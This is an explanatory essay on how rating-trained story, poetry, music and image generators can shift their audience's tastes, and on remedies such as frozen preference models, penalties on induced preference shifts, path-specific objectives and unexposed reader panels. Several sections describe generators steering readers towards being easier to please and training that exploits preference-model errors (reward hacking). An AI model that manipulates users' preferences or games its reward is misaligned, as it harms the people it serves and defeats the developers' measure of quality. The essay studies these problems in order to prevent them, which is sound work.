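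People also care how their preferences change. Ruth might want to learn to love difficult poetry by reading it with friends, but dislike the idea of an app raising the difficulty without telling her.

Taking such wishes into account can lead to different verdicts for the two readers. Suppose that Ruth in January values becoming a reader of difficult poetry as much as 25 extra stars. By her original taste, the ten new poems then score 35 and the old ones 30. Her new taste also prefers the new poems, so they pass ParetoUD. If Martin in January considers losing his patience as bad as losing 25 stars, his ten new poems score −15 by his original taste and fail. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions rate a change from one taste to another.

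Leaving a taste unchanged can also be a harm. Ashton and Franklin warn that a system could trap people in preferences they want to leave behind. A generator would do this to Ruth if it kept giving her simple verse because that reliably earned three stars.

They propose asking for consent before a recommendation that would change somebody's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. That would be hard for a generator, because no single poem changes Ruth much and nobody can predict its effect. It is easier to adapt their other suggestion, that a system could tell users what it thinks they like, such as 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. A poetry app could also ask readers now and then what they wish they enjoyed more.

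Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could change these wishes too. They think such wishes are more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't know how easily a system could shift them. By December Martin may believe that his love of difficult poetry was just snobbery. A record of what he wanted in January would show that he would have objected to the change then, but not whether he has been manipulated or has learned something about himself.

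### Wanting a taste one doesn't yet have

When Ruth says in January that she wants to enjoy difficult poetry, she doesn't yet know what that would be like. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in her 2018 book *Aspiration*, argues that people can still pursue a value they only partly grasp, and do so rationally. A student in a music appreciation class may listen to a symphony mainly because she trusts that there is something in it to hear. She knows that this is an incomplete reason, and she expects to find better ones as she learns. (Carroll and colleagues list Callard among philosophers who see no rational basis for decisions that change the self, but her book argues against that view.)

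If Ruth is an aspirant in this sense, the generator helps her much as a teacher would, because she is working towards the new taste herself. Martin wasn't working towards a new taste, but that doesn't prove the generator harmed him. People also pick up good tastes without trying, as a child might in a house full of folk songs. Aspiration doesn't guarantee a good result either, as Derek's aspiration to be a poet shows.

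### Does the reader notice more?

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume considers the view that everyone's taste is equally right because beauty exists only in the mind. He replies that anyone who called the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal would seem absurd. He argues that some people perceive more than others, and illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the barrel is emptied, revealing an old key on a leather thong.

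Hume thinks people acquire this delicacy through practice. He recommends reading an important work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused. The exposure research described earlier gives his view some support, since people came to like challenging portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they merely saw them.

His barrel example can be adapted to tell Ruth's change from Martin's. A researcher could take several poems that neither reader knows, replace one word in each with a duller one, and ask both readers to find the replaced words in January and again in December. If Ruth has learned to read difficult poetry, she should find more of them in December. If Martin finds fewer, he has lost skill as well as interest. If he finds as many as before and still prefers simple verse, his change looks more like a considered choice.

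The test doesn't measure consent, since a strict teacher could sharpen the ear of a pupil who hated every lesson. Noticing more may not make people happier, either. Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner, but he insists that delicate taste in writing is always desirable because it is the source of the finest and most innocent pleasures. Yet a reader who notices every flaw may enjoy fewer poems.

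Objecting to every influence that bypasses reasons would also be too strict. Kanwal and Tran cite Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habit. Parents who read rhymes to a toddler every night don't give the child reasons to like the rhymes, but they build an ear for language that the child can later use to reject them. A generator that raised its ratings by sending poems when it predicted a reader would be lonely would not build that ability.

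Telling readers about this wouldn't necessarily make it acceptable. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing a person's preferences without that person's permission, and they think it can succeed even with people who know exactly how it works.

### Is an easily pleased audience better off?

A defender of the generator could say that Martin used to give his poems three stars and now gives them five. He isn't asking for help, and critics have always looked down on popular pleasures. If simple verse makes him happy, calling the change a harm sounds like snobbery.

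Martin's ratings don't clearly show that he is happier, because that conclusion requires comparing ratings he gave before and after his taste changed. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense. If Martin now expects little of a poem, he could give it five stars and still enjoy it less than one he gave three stars when he expected a great deal.

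But Martin may really be happier, and the best answer to the defender accepts that. The objection to paternalism is that people should decide for themselves what to enjoy. If the company trained the generator to earn high ratings over the whole year, and the generator made Martin easier to please because that raised its ratings, then his new taste came from the company's training objective and not from his own decision. As with the fox, his contentment afterwards can't count as permission. Anyone who objects to critics choosing Martin's poems for his own good should also object to a company choosing his taste to raise its ratings.

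This answer applies less strongly to drift, where nobody aimed at the change and the generator got no extra reward for causing it. Martin may still have lost something he valued, but so have people who move to a new city and gradually stop going to concerts. The company's responsibility grows once it has measured the drift, because it could then ask readers like Martin whether they want the change to continue. Some would say yes. If Martin had told the company in January that he was tired of working so hard at poems and wanted something restful, it would be hard to call his new taste a harm.

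## Frozen preference models and penalties on taste change

If the company doesn't want its generator to gain from making Martin easier to please, it can fit a preference model to the ratings readers give in January and score every later poem with that model, without updating it. Under the invented ratings in the last section, the simple poems that Martin came to love would then score lower than the difficult ones, whatever he likes by December.

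Everitt and colleagues proposed this remedy for recommenders. The designer rewards the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, rather than for actual clicks. With a generator, stories affect readers' taste, which affects their ratings, then the preference model and the reward. Freezing the preference model stops new ratings from changing it. Taste then no longer affects the reward, which removes the incentive to control taste that Kasirzadeh and Evans traced in recommenders. The stories still affect their own scores, so the generator still has a reason to write well by January's standard.

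### What freezing leaves open

The stories also still change readers' taste when the preference model is frozen. In the example of demanding stories, a generator fitted once to the original taste stays at 0.8, and readers' taste falls from 1 to 0.9 as they get used to its stories. Freezing prevents the further fall that retraining would cause, but not this first one.

A frozen model can even reward steering if it takes reading history into account, as with the readers who rate cliffhangers more highly after finishing ten of them. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what a user would click on if earlier posts had not influenced them. They suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if a user saw it alone. For stories, a developer could use only readers' ratings of the first story they read.

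Managers can also restore the incentive to change tastes by choosing between model versions based on long live tests. To avoid this, they would have to use the frozen score for that decision too, or keep the live tests short.

The reward may also include something closely tied to taste. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that removing an incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If readers whose tastes are easy to satisfy renew their subscriptions more often, a generator rewarded for renewals has much the same incentive to change taste as one rewarded for ratings.

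### Over-optimising a fixed score

A generator cannot change a frozen preference model, but training can exploit the model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains why accuracy on past votes offers limited protection. A preference model may be right on average about the works people compared, while optimisation moves the generator towards the works the model overrates.

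Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human votes were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" preference model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller preference models on its verdicts, optimised generators against those, and checked the results with the gold model. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

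$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and the original. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the preference model. The gold score at first rises with training and later falls, while the score from the smaller model keeps rising.

A KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off in their experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they caution that this may depend on their settings. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for images. Runs with and without the penalty showed the same kinds of flaws once they reached the same reward, and the penalty mainly changed how long they took to reach it.

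The amount of voting data limits how much a generator can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement of roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $\sigma$ is how much works vary in quality, and $p$ is the share of possible works that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting errors. The same square-root-logarithm pattern closely fitted the experiments, which again used a large model in place of people.

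More comparisons therefore raise the ceiling slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons, the number used for Google DeepMind's music system, to 30 million raises it by only about 17%. A company that freezes its preference model also freezes $M$. If it trains each version from the previous one, each moves further from the original generator, so all the versions together have to stay under the same ceiling.

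Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator against HPS, a preference model fitted to human choices. The pictures became over-saturated, and some had duplicated limbs or blended a person with a bear. HPS was poor at detecting such defects. In a test on 202 pairs, each with one sound picture and one defective one, it scored the sound picture higher 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

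Adding a second reward from an object detector helped only partly. Hong and colleagues then added a reward model built to spot defects. On one benchmark, this raised the HPS-trained generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each.

A generator can also settle on one style without making obvious mistakes. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, describe a prompt for a minimalist picture that produced a glossy, over-rendered one, which the preference model scored high and a human judge scored low. Adding the word "realistic" to a glossy picture's prompt lowered the picture's score, which suggested a way to correct the bias. They learn a general correction like this before training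 the generator, and report more varied pictures that people also like better.

This narrowing affects taste as well as quality. If people come to like what they see most often, a generator that makes mostly glossy pictures will shift its audience's taste towards gloss, even though nothing rewards it for doing so. Viewers used to the look may then stop objecting to it. Live ratings would recover, and the company could conclude that the frozen model had been right.

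*StoryAlign* (2026) finds that existing preference models for stories capture human preferences poorly and often favour stories by language models over stories by people. This is not always an error, since the readers in Klinge and colleagues' experiment also preferred GPT-4o's stories to the competition winners. But training a generator against a model that overrates machine-written prose puts little pressure on it to write differently.

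### A standard that ages

Freezing a preference model preserves the preferences of particular raters at a particular time. If the January raters mostly liked brisk, neatly resolved stories, later readers who dislike such stories have no influence on the reward. Some of the raters may also be models. The story-scoring model in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) learns from human preferences and from the consensus of strong "teacher" models, so freezing it would preserve that consensus too.

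A frozen model also misses changes in taste that the generator didn't cause. Readers may tire of detective stories because of television, or want gentler fiction after a bad year. The model can also become less accurate for reasons unrelated to taste, as Meta's preference models for role-play characters may have done. The training data for a model fitted in January includes no votes on subjects and techniques that first appear in June.

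Frozen preference models underrate new styles the most. A model fitted to the votes of Paris exhibition-goers in 1860 would probably have scored early Impressionist pictures badly, since they lacked the finish that visitors expected. Its scores would have stayed the same even after people came to love those pictures. In the terms of the last section, a frozen model implements initial reward, so it protects Martin but never gives Ruth a harder poem. It avoids one danger of that objective if its score depends only on the text, because the generator then gains nothing by preventing Ruth from acquiring new tastes.

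### Refreshing on a schedule

A compromise is to keep the preference model fixed for, say, six months, then refit it to new votes. This reduces over-optimisation, because people get to judge the odd works that the old model overrated. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new preference model for each. The final gold score then rises by

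$$\beta\, d \log k$$

if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so the second refresh helps less than the first. Refreshing does nothing about the losses contained in $\alpha$, such as reward that training wastes on random noise in the scores.

This estimate assumes that the judges' taste never changes. If exposure has changed it, the new votes bring that change into the reward. The table combines the estimate with the example of demanding stories, assuming that readers fully adjust between refreshes. The table is only an illustration, because its two right-hand columns come from separate models.

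| Refreshes | Generator's setting | Readers' taste | Gain in gold score, in units of $\beta d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.39 |

Taste would eventually settle at 0.83. The first refresh allows 60% of the remaining drift, and the first three together allow about 94%. Refreshing less often only delays the drift, while keeping some old votes changes where it ends. If January's votes make up half the data at every refresh, the setting settles at 0.75 and taste at 0.875, but the developer responds more slowly to changes that readers would want it to follow.

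A refresh also picks up changes in who is reading, because readers who disliked the generator may have left before the new vote. It restores the incentive to steer tastes only if training or selection rewards earlier works for scores under the new model. For example, a company might keep whichever training method leads to the highest scores over several refreshes. Having the new stories judged by people who haven't read the generator's earlier ones would update the standard with less of the drift the generator causes.

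### Penalising departures from "safe shifts"

A frozen preference model leaves out the effect of works on taste. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose to predict that effect before a system is released and penalize the system for it. Their method first trains a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. It then simulates how those preferences would change under a new recommender and compares the result with changes that the designers consider safe.

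They suggest two standards of safety. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is the change that would occur if the user received random recommendations. The distance from either standard is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ lists the features of the item the user chose at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's taste under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the taste the user would have had under the safe standard. Each product measures how much somebody with that taste likes the item. If a reader's new taste gives ten stories five stars each and the safe taste would have given them three, the distance is 20.

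The measure covers only the works a person chose, so it can miss changes in taste for other works. Suppose a reader starts out enjoying both simple and difficult poems, receives only simple ones, and loses the taste for difficult ones. If the reader likes simple poems exactly as much as before, $D$ is zero.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users to a predictable region. The reward for the penalised versions gave equal weight to engagement as measured by users' current, initial and "natural" tastes.

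| Recommender | Current taste | Initial taste | "Natural" taste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the total, the ordinary long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. The penalised recommender did best partly because it was trained on the same total. It also earned about 30% less engagement than its unpenalised counterpart, a loss that a company might not accept as readily as the researchers do.

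These figures come from training and testing with full access to the simulated users. In a harder test, the recommenders trained on a learned model of the users instead. The penalised version still did far better, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised version. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it understated how badly the unpenalised version did, estimating its total at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

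To use the method on real people, a developer would need to know how their tastes affect their choices. Clicks alone don't show whether people have come to like jazz more or have been offered more of it, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule for how people choose. Their predictions held up fairly well when they deliberately used a somewhat wrong rule, but nobody knows how wrong the rule would be for real readers. The developer would also need past data varied enough to predict the effect of new works. This is harder for a generator, which may write in a style that no reader in the data has encountered.

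We also don't know what a reader's taste would have become without the generator. Random stories from the same generator would be a poor substitute for the novels, films and friends' recommendations the reader would have had instead. Even with a correct estimate, Ruth's new love of difficult poetry would count as a departure, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

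The penalty can reduce both drift and steering, which freezing the preference model cannot do once people start reading. But because the penalty uses people's initial tastes as the standard, it can give a system an incentive to discourage new interests, as can the initial-reward objective in the last section.

### Rewarding only the effects that bypass taste

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the reason to influence taste in either direction. They call something delicate if designers can't easily say what it should be and a system could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their method rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. In their notation, the system maximises

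$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

which is the reward if it takes action $a$ while the delicate state $Z$ develops as it would have done after a default action $\bar a$.

One of their examples is an agent fetching ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as if pushing would leave the person on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A generator trained like this would have no reason to give readers a taste for cliffhangers, but it would still write them for readers who had acquired the taste elsewhere.

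Designers can choose values for the delicate state in several ways. They can simulate how taste would develop under a trusted default system, use a rule for how taste usually changes, or hold taste at a recorded value. Farquhar and colleagues note that a frozen preference model is an example of the last approach.

A path-specific objective, the more general method, is useful for serial fiction, where an opening chapter can raise later ratings by setting up the plot or by changing readers' taste. A frozen model that scores each chapter separately counts neither effect. A path-specific objective could reward a slow first chapter for setting up a later murder, without rewarding it for making readers like murder stories more.

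That reward is difficult to calculate because the developer needs to know how somebody would rate the second chapter if they had read the first but had the taste of somebody who had read something else. No real reader is in that position. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify such effects. The developer must add assumptions about how taste works, or use a simulation that contains them. The developer must also be able to separate taste from everything else a story changes, and a reader's growing fondness for a detective could count as either taste or plot.

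Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as acceptable to influence. All three ways of filling in the delicate state made interests change less, without meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more of it later.

Readers' interests still changed under every method, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because the simulation made people more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. A taste for difficult poetry may be less stable, particularly for somebody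 like Martin, who could lose it after a year without practice.

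## Panels of people not exposed to the model's work

Penalties on taste change and path-specific objectives both need an estimate of the taste readers would have had without the generator. People who have never read its stories can help provide one. A developer can use their judgements to check whether readers' taste has changed, and also as the reward.

### Two kinds of story, two groups of readers

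Before launch, the developer randomly assigns some people to read the generator's stories and others to read something else. A year later, the developer asks both groups to rate stories from the original generator and the latest version, without saying which is which.

In the example of demanding stories, retraining moves the generator from 0.8 to 0.67 and its readers' taste from 1 to 0.83, while the taste of unexposed people stays at 1. A lower loss means a better reception.

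| Readers | Loss of original stories | Loss of latest stories | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 0.200 | 0.222 | Original |
| Exposed | 0.161 | 0.139 | Latest |

The groups disagree about which stories are better. Since chance decided who read what, exposure must have caused the disagreement.

If the latest version is instead still set at 0.8 but writes less clumsily, the difficulty term falls from $0.25\,\theta^2$ to $0.15\,\theta^2$. Every reader's loss then falls by 0.064, whatever their taste, so both groups prefer the latest stories by the same amount.

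Both things can happen together. A less clumsy generator set at 0.67 would have a loss of 0.178 among unexposed people and 0.094 among exposed people, so both groups would prefer it to the original. But the exposed group would prefer it by 0.067 and the unexposed group by only 0.022. Statisticians call the difference between these two gaps an interaction:

$$I = (L_{U,\text{new}} - L_{U,\text{old}}) - (L_{E,\text{new}} - L_{E,\text{old}})$$

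Here $L$ is the loss, and $U$ and $E$ are the unexposed and exposed groups. $I$ is 0.044 both in this case and in the table, so a change in taste can appear without a reversal.

The test must include the original stories because exposed readers may be more generous raters in general. In the table, they rate even the original stories higher than unexposed people do. If generosity raises all of a group's ratings equally, it cancels out of $I$.

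### How many people the test needs

If each person rates one story, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% significance level needs roughly

$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{I^2} \approx \frac{31\,\sigma^2}{I^2}$$

people for each of the four combinations of readers and stories, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. Suppose that $\sigma$ is one star and that unexposed people prefer the original stories by 0.2 stars.

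| Exposed people's preference | Interaction, in stars | People per combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest, by 0.2 stars | 0.4 | 196 | 784 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |
| Original, by 0.1 stars | 0.1 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

Showing only that unexposed people prefer the original stories would take 392 people for each kind of story. The statistics blog Data Colada likewise finds that testing whether an effect disappears takes at least twice as many people per group as testing for the effect itself. Detecting a complete reversal would take far fewer people, but a developer can't count on finding one.

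If the stories have also improved, unexposed people might prefer the latest ones by 0.15 stars and exposed people by 0.25. The interaction is then 0.1 stars, and detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average preference of 0.2 stars. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) takes its title from this ratio.

Asking each person to choose between an original story and one of the latest usually reduces the number of people needed. If everyone made one choice, detecting a shift of nine percentage points, as in Cutting's lecture experiment with Impressionist paintings, would take about 480 people in each group. Detecting a shift of three points would take about 4,350 in each.

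More people can't make up for too few stories, though. If a test uses five pairs and one of the latest stories happens to include a very funny dog, adding a thousand readers will mostly give a more precise measure of the dog's appeal.

### Long-term holdout groups

Some online services already withhold a feature from a random group of users, called a holdout group, for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used one that Facebook started in 2013. When people join, Facebook uses a calculation on their user ID to assign 0.5% of them to a group that never sees ads in the newsfeed. New users keep joining both groups, so the unexposed group doesn't shrink to a few old accounts.

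In 2022 the researchers offered 53,083 of these users between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. The median user without ads would accept $31.95, and the median user with ads would accept $31.04. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18. The experiment measured how much people value Facebook rather than their taste, but a story service could ask a similar holdout group to judge stories.

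Even with its own survey system, Facebook invited 9.6 million users to get 108,679 to start the survey, and only 1.2 million saw the invitation. Response rates also differed between the two groups, at 3.1% and 2.4%. A similar gap could make a test of taste misleading if readers who love the generator are more likely to answer its surveys.

A streaming service could easily keep generated songs from some of its listeners. An app that offers only generated stories would have to give its holdout group human-written stories or keep that group on the model's first version. The second option would show only the effect of later versions.

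The test also has to run long enough. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service, that varied the number of ads for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have suggested. In a later Pandora experiment, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions settled in under six months. Taste may take a different amount of time from either, so steady subscriptions wouldn't show that taste had stopped changing.

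Many companies run holdouts without a plan for using them. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, says that most holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and advises running one only with a clear objective.

### Measuring what people learned from past exposure

An ordinary long-term test compares people who receive different things, so it mixes the effect of what they receive now with the effect of what they received before. Google's advertising researchers had this problem with search ads, because people who have seen many poor ads learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) solves it by adding a post-period, in which both groups get the same ads after months of different ones. Any remaining difference in their clicks comes from their earlier experience.

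A post-period gives no results until the main test is over. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers also took a fresh random sample each day from users who normally saw the usual ads, and showed them the new ads for that day only. They compared these users with people who saw the new ads every day. Both groups saw the same kind of ads on the day of the comparison, and only their histories differed. (Google tracked browser cookies, so one person could count as several users.)

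*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people's willingness to click on ads moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and that the direction depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on before. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the paper says was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have supported showing more ads.

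A story service could give all its readers the same mixture of original and latest stories for a week. It should measure their preferences early, because reading the mixture also affects their tastes. If taste moves a tenth of the remaining distance to its new level each week, about 65% of the difference between exposed and unexposed readers will be gone after ten weeks on the same mixture.

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, object that the daily samples need a large pool of users and substantial changes to a company's testing system. Their alternative at Microsoft compares how much each group's behaviour has changed since the start of the test. It needs no extra groups, but it is more likely to give a wrong result when something else changes the treatment's effect over time, as retraining a generator every month would.

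They also warn that the people with the most days of exposure are probably the most loyal users, so comparing heavy readers with light ones cannot replace random assignment. Leaving out people who quit causes a related error. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, simulated a streaming service that put ads between streams. Ad clicks per remaining user rose at first and then returned almost to normal, which looks harmless, but so many users had left that the service's total value fell. A test of taste should therefore include readers who stopped using the generator.

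### Who counts as unexposed

Recruiting people who say they have never read AI-generated fiction would be cheaper, but people who avoid it are unusual. If people who love demanding fiction stay away from the app and everyone else subscribes, the non-subscribers will prefer the original stories and the subscribers will prefer the latest ones. The table would then show the same reversal even if nobody's taste had changed.

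Paying existing readers to stop is unreliable too. In the Facebook study, 170 people accepted an emailed offer to deactivate their accounts for a month, but only 113 kept them deactivated that long. The readers who manage to stop may be those who care least about the stories. A developer would do better to start with people who are new to the generator and randomly choose half of them to receive its stories.

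Panel members can still be exposed indirectly, such as when a friend retells one of the model's stories or a novelist copies its style. The ad experiments had milder versions of this problem. Facebook's holdout group still saw a few ads outside the newsfeed, and about a fifth of Pandora's listening happened on devices the experiment did not affect.

The test weakens quickly if the model's work has influenced the supposedly unexposed group. Suppose this group's taste has moved half as far as the readers' taste, to 0.917. The original and latest stories then have the same loss for this group, 0.174, so the reversal disappears. The interaction is also half as large, so detecting it takes four times as many people.

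Hearing one AI-generated song in a playlist hardly disqualifies someone from a panel. Streaming listeners still hear so little AI-generated music that plenty of them could join a music panel. But the pool of eligible people could shrink. Models from different developers tend to write alike, so someone who has never used one model may know its style from another. If a whole generation grows up with AI-generated stories, researchers could still compare people who have read more of them with people who have read fewer, but they would have to guess what people who had read none would like.

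### The panel's votes as a reward

Suppose the developer refits its preference model every month to the votes of a fully unexposed panel. The panel's taste stays at 1 and the generator at 0.8. If a television series raised the panel's taste to 1.1, the generator would move to 0.88, whereas a frozen preference model would keep it at 0.8. Even a generator trained on its total reward over a year would gain nothing by making subscribers easier to please, because subscribers don't vote.

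Subscribers' taste still drifts from 1 to 0.9, as it would with a frozen model. Their loss is also higher, at 0.170, compared with 0.139 if the company had retrained on their own ratings. If the generator's stories reach the panel, some of the drift that retraining causes returns. When the stories influence the panel half as strongly as they influence subscribers, repeated retraining settles at 0.75.

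Panel members are also exposed to the model's work when they judge it. If subscribers read five stories a week and their taste moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward the model's work each week, a panel member who has judged 20 stories has moved about a third of the way. Limiting each member to five pairs of stories would keep this shift below a fifth. But collecting 300,000 comparisons, the number used for Google DeepMind's music system, would then take 60,000 people, and each refit would need new ones. This might be affordable for short poems but would be hopeless for novels.

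The panel's inexperience is a separate problem. Ruth, who learned to love difficult poetry, would have voted against her favourite poems before she learned to read them. A panel of beginners would keep rejecting such poems, and a crossed test would show the same reversal for Ruth's change as for Martin's move to simpler verse. The developer could first give panel members several months of difficult poems by other writers, so that they learn to read such work without getting used to the generator. But whoever chooses those poems will influence what the panel likes.

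### Rotating panels, archives and experts

A rotating panel replaces its members after a few judgements, while a fixed panel keeps them. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), which draws on tests at YouTube, explains that estimates become precise faster when users move in and out of an experiment than when the same users stay, because one person's responses on different days resemble each other. A fixed panel can show how each member changes, but its members get used to the generator as they judge its work. Archived ratings and experts are two cheaper ways to limit the current audience's influence.

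| Source | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating unexposed panel | The present taste of people new to the generator | Constant recruitment |
| Archived ratings | Past taste, for works that existed then | Almost nothing once collected |
| Experts | Trained judgement of present works | High pay for each vote, and few votes |

Experts can recognise merits that beginners miss, which helps them judge works that take time to like. But an expert who ranks one generator's songs every week soon becomes one of its most exposed listeners. Experts' preferences may also differ from the audience's for reasons unrelated to exposure, since experts may care about things that most listeners never notice.

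A developer can use archived votes to help check whether a panel's taste has changed, though not to judge later stories directly. The developer could keep 200 pairs of stories from January, with the votes people cast then, and include some of them in every later round. If a rotating panel still votes as people did in January, exposure to the generator's work has probably not changed its taste much. If its votes differ, either exposure has changed its taste or something else has. A second panel in a country where the generator isn't available could help tell these causes apart, as long as people in both countries otherwise read and watch mostly the same things.
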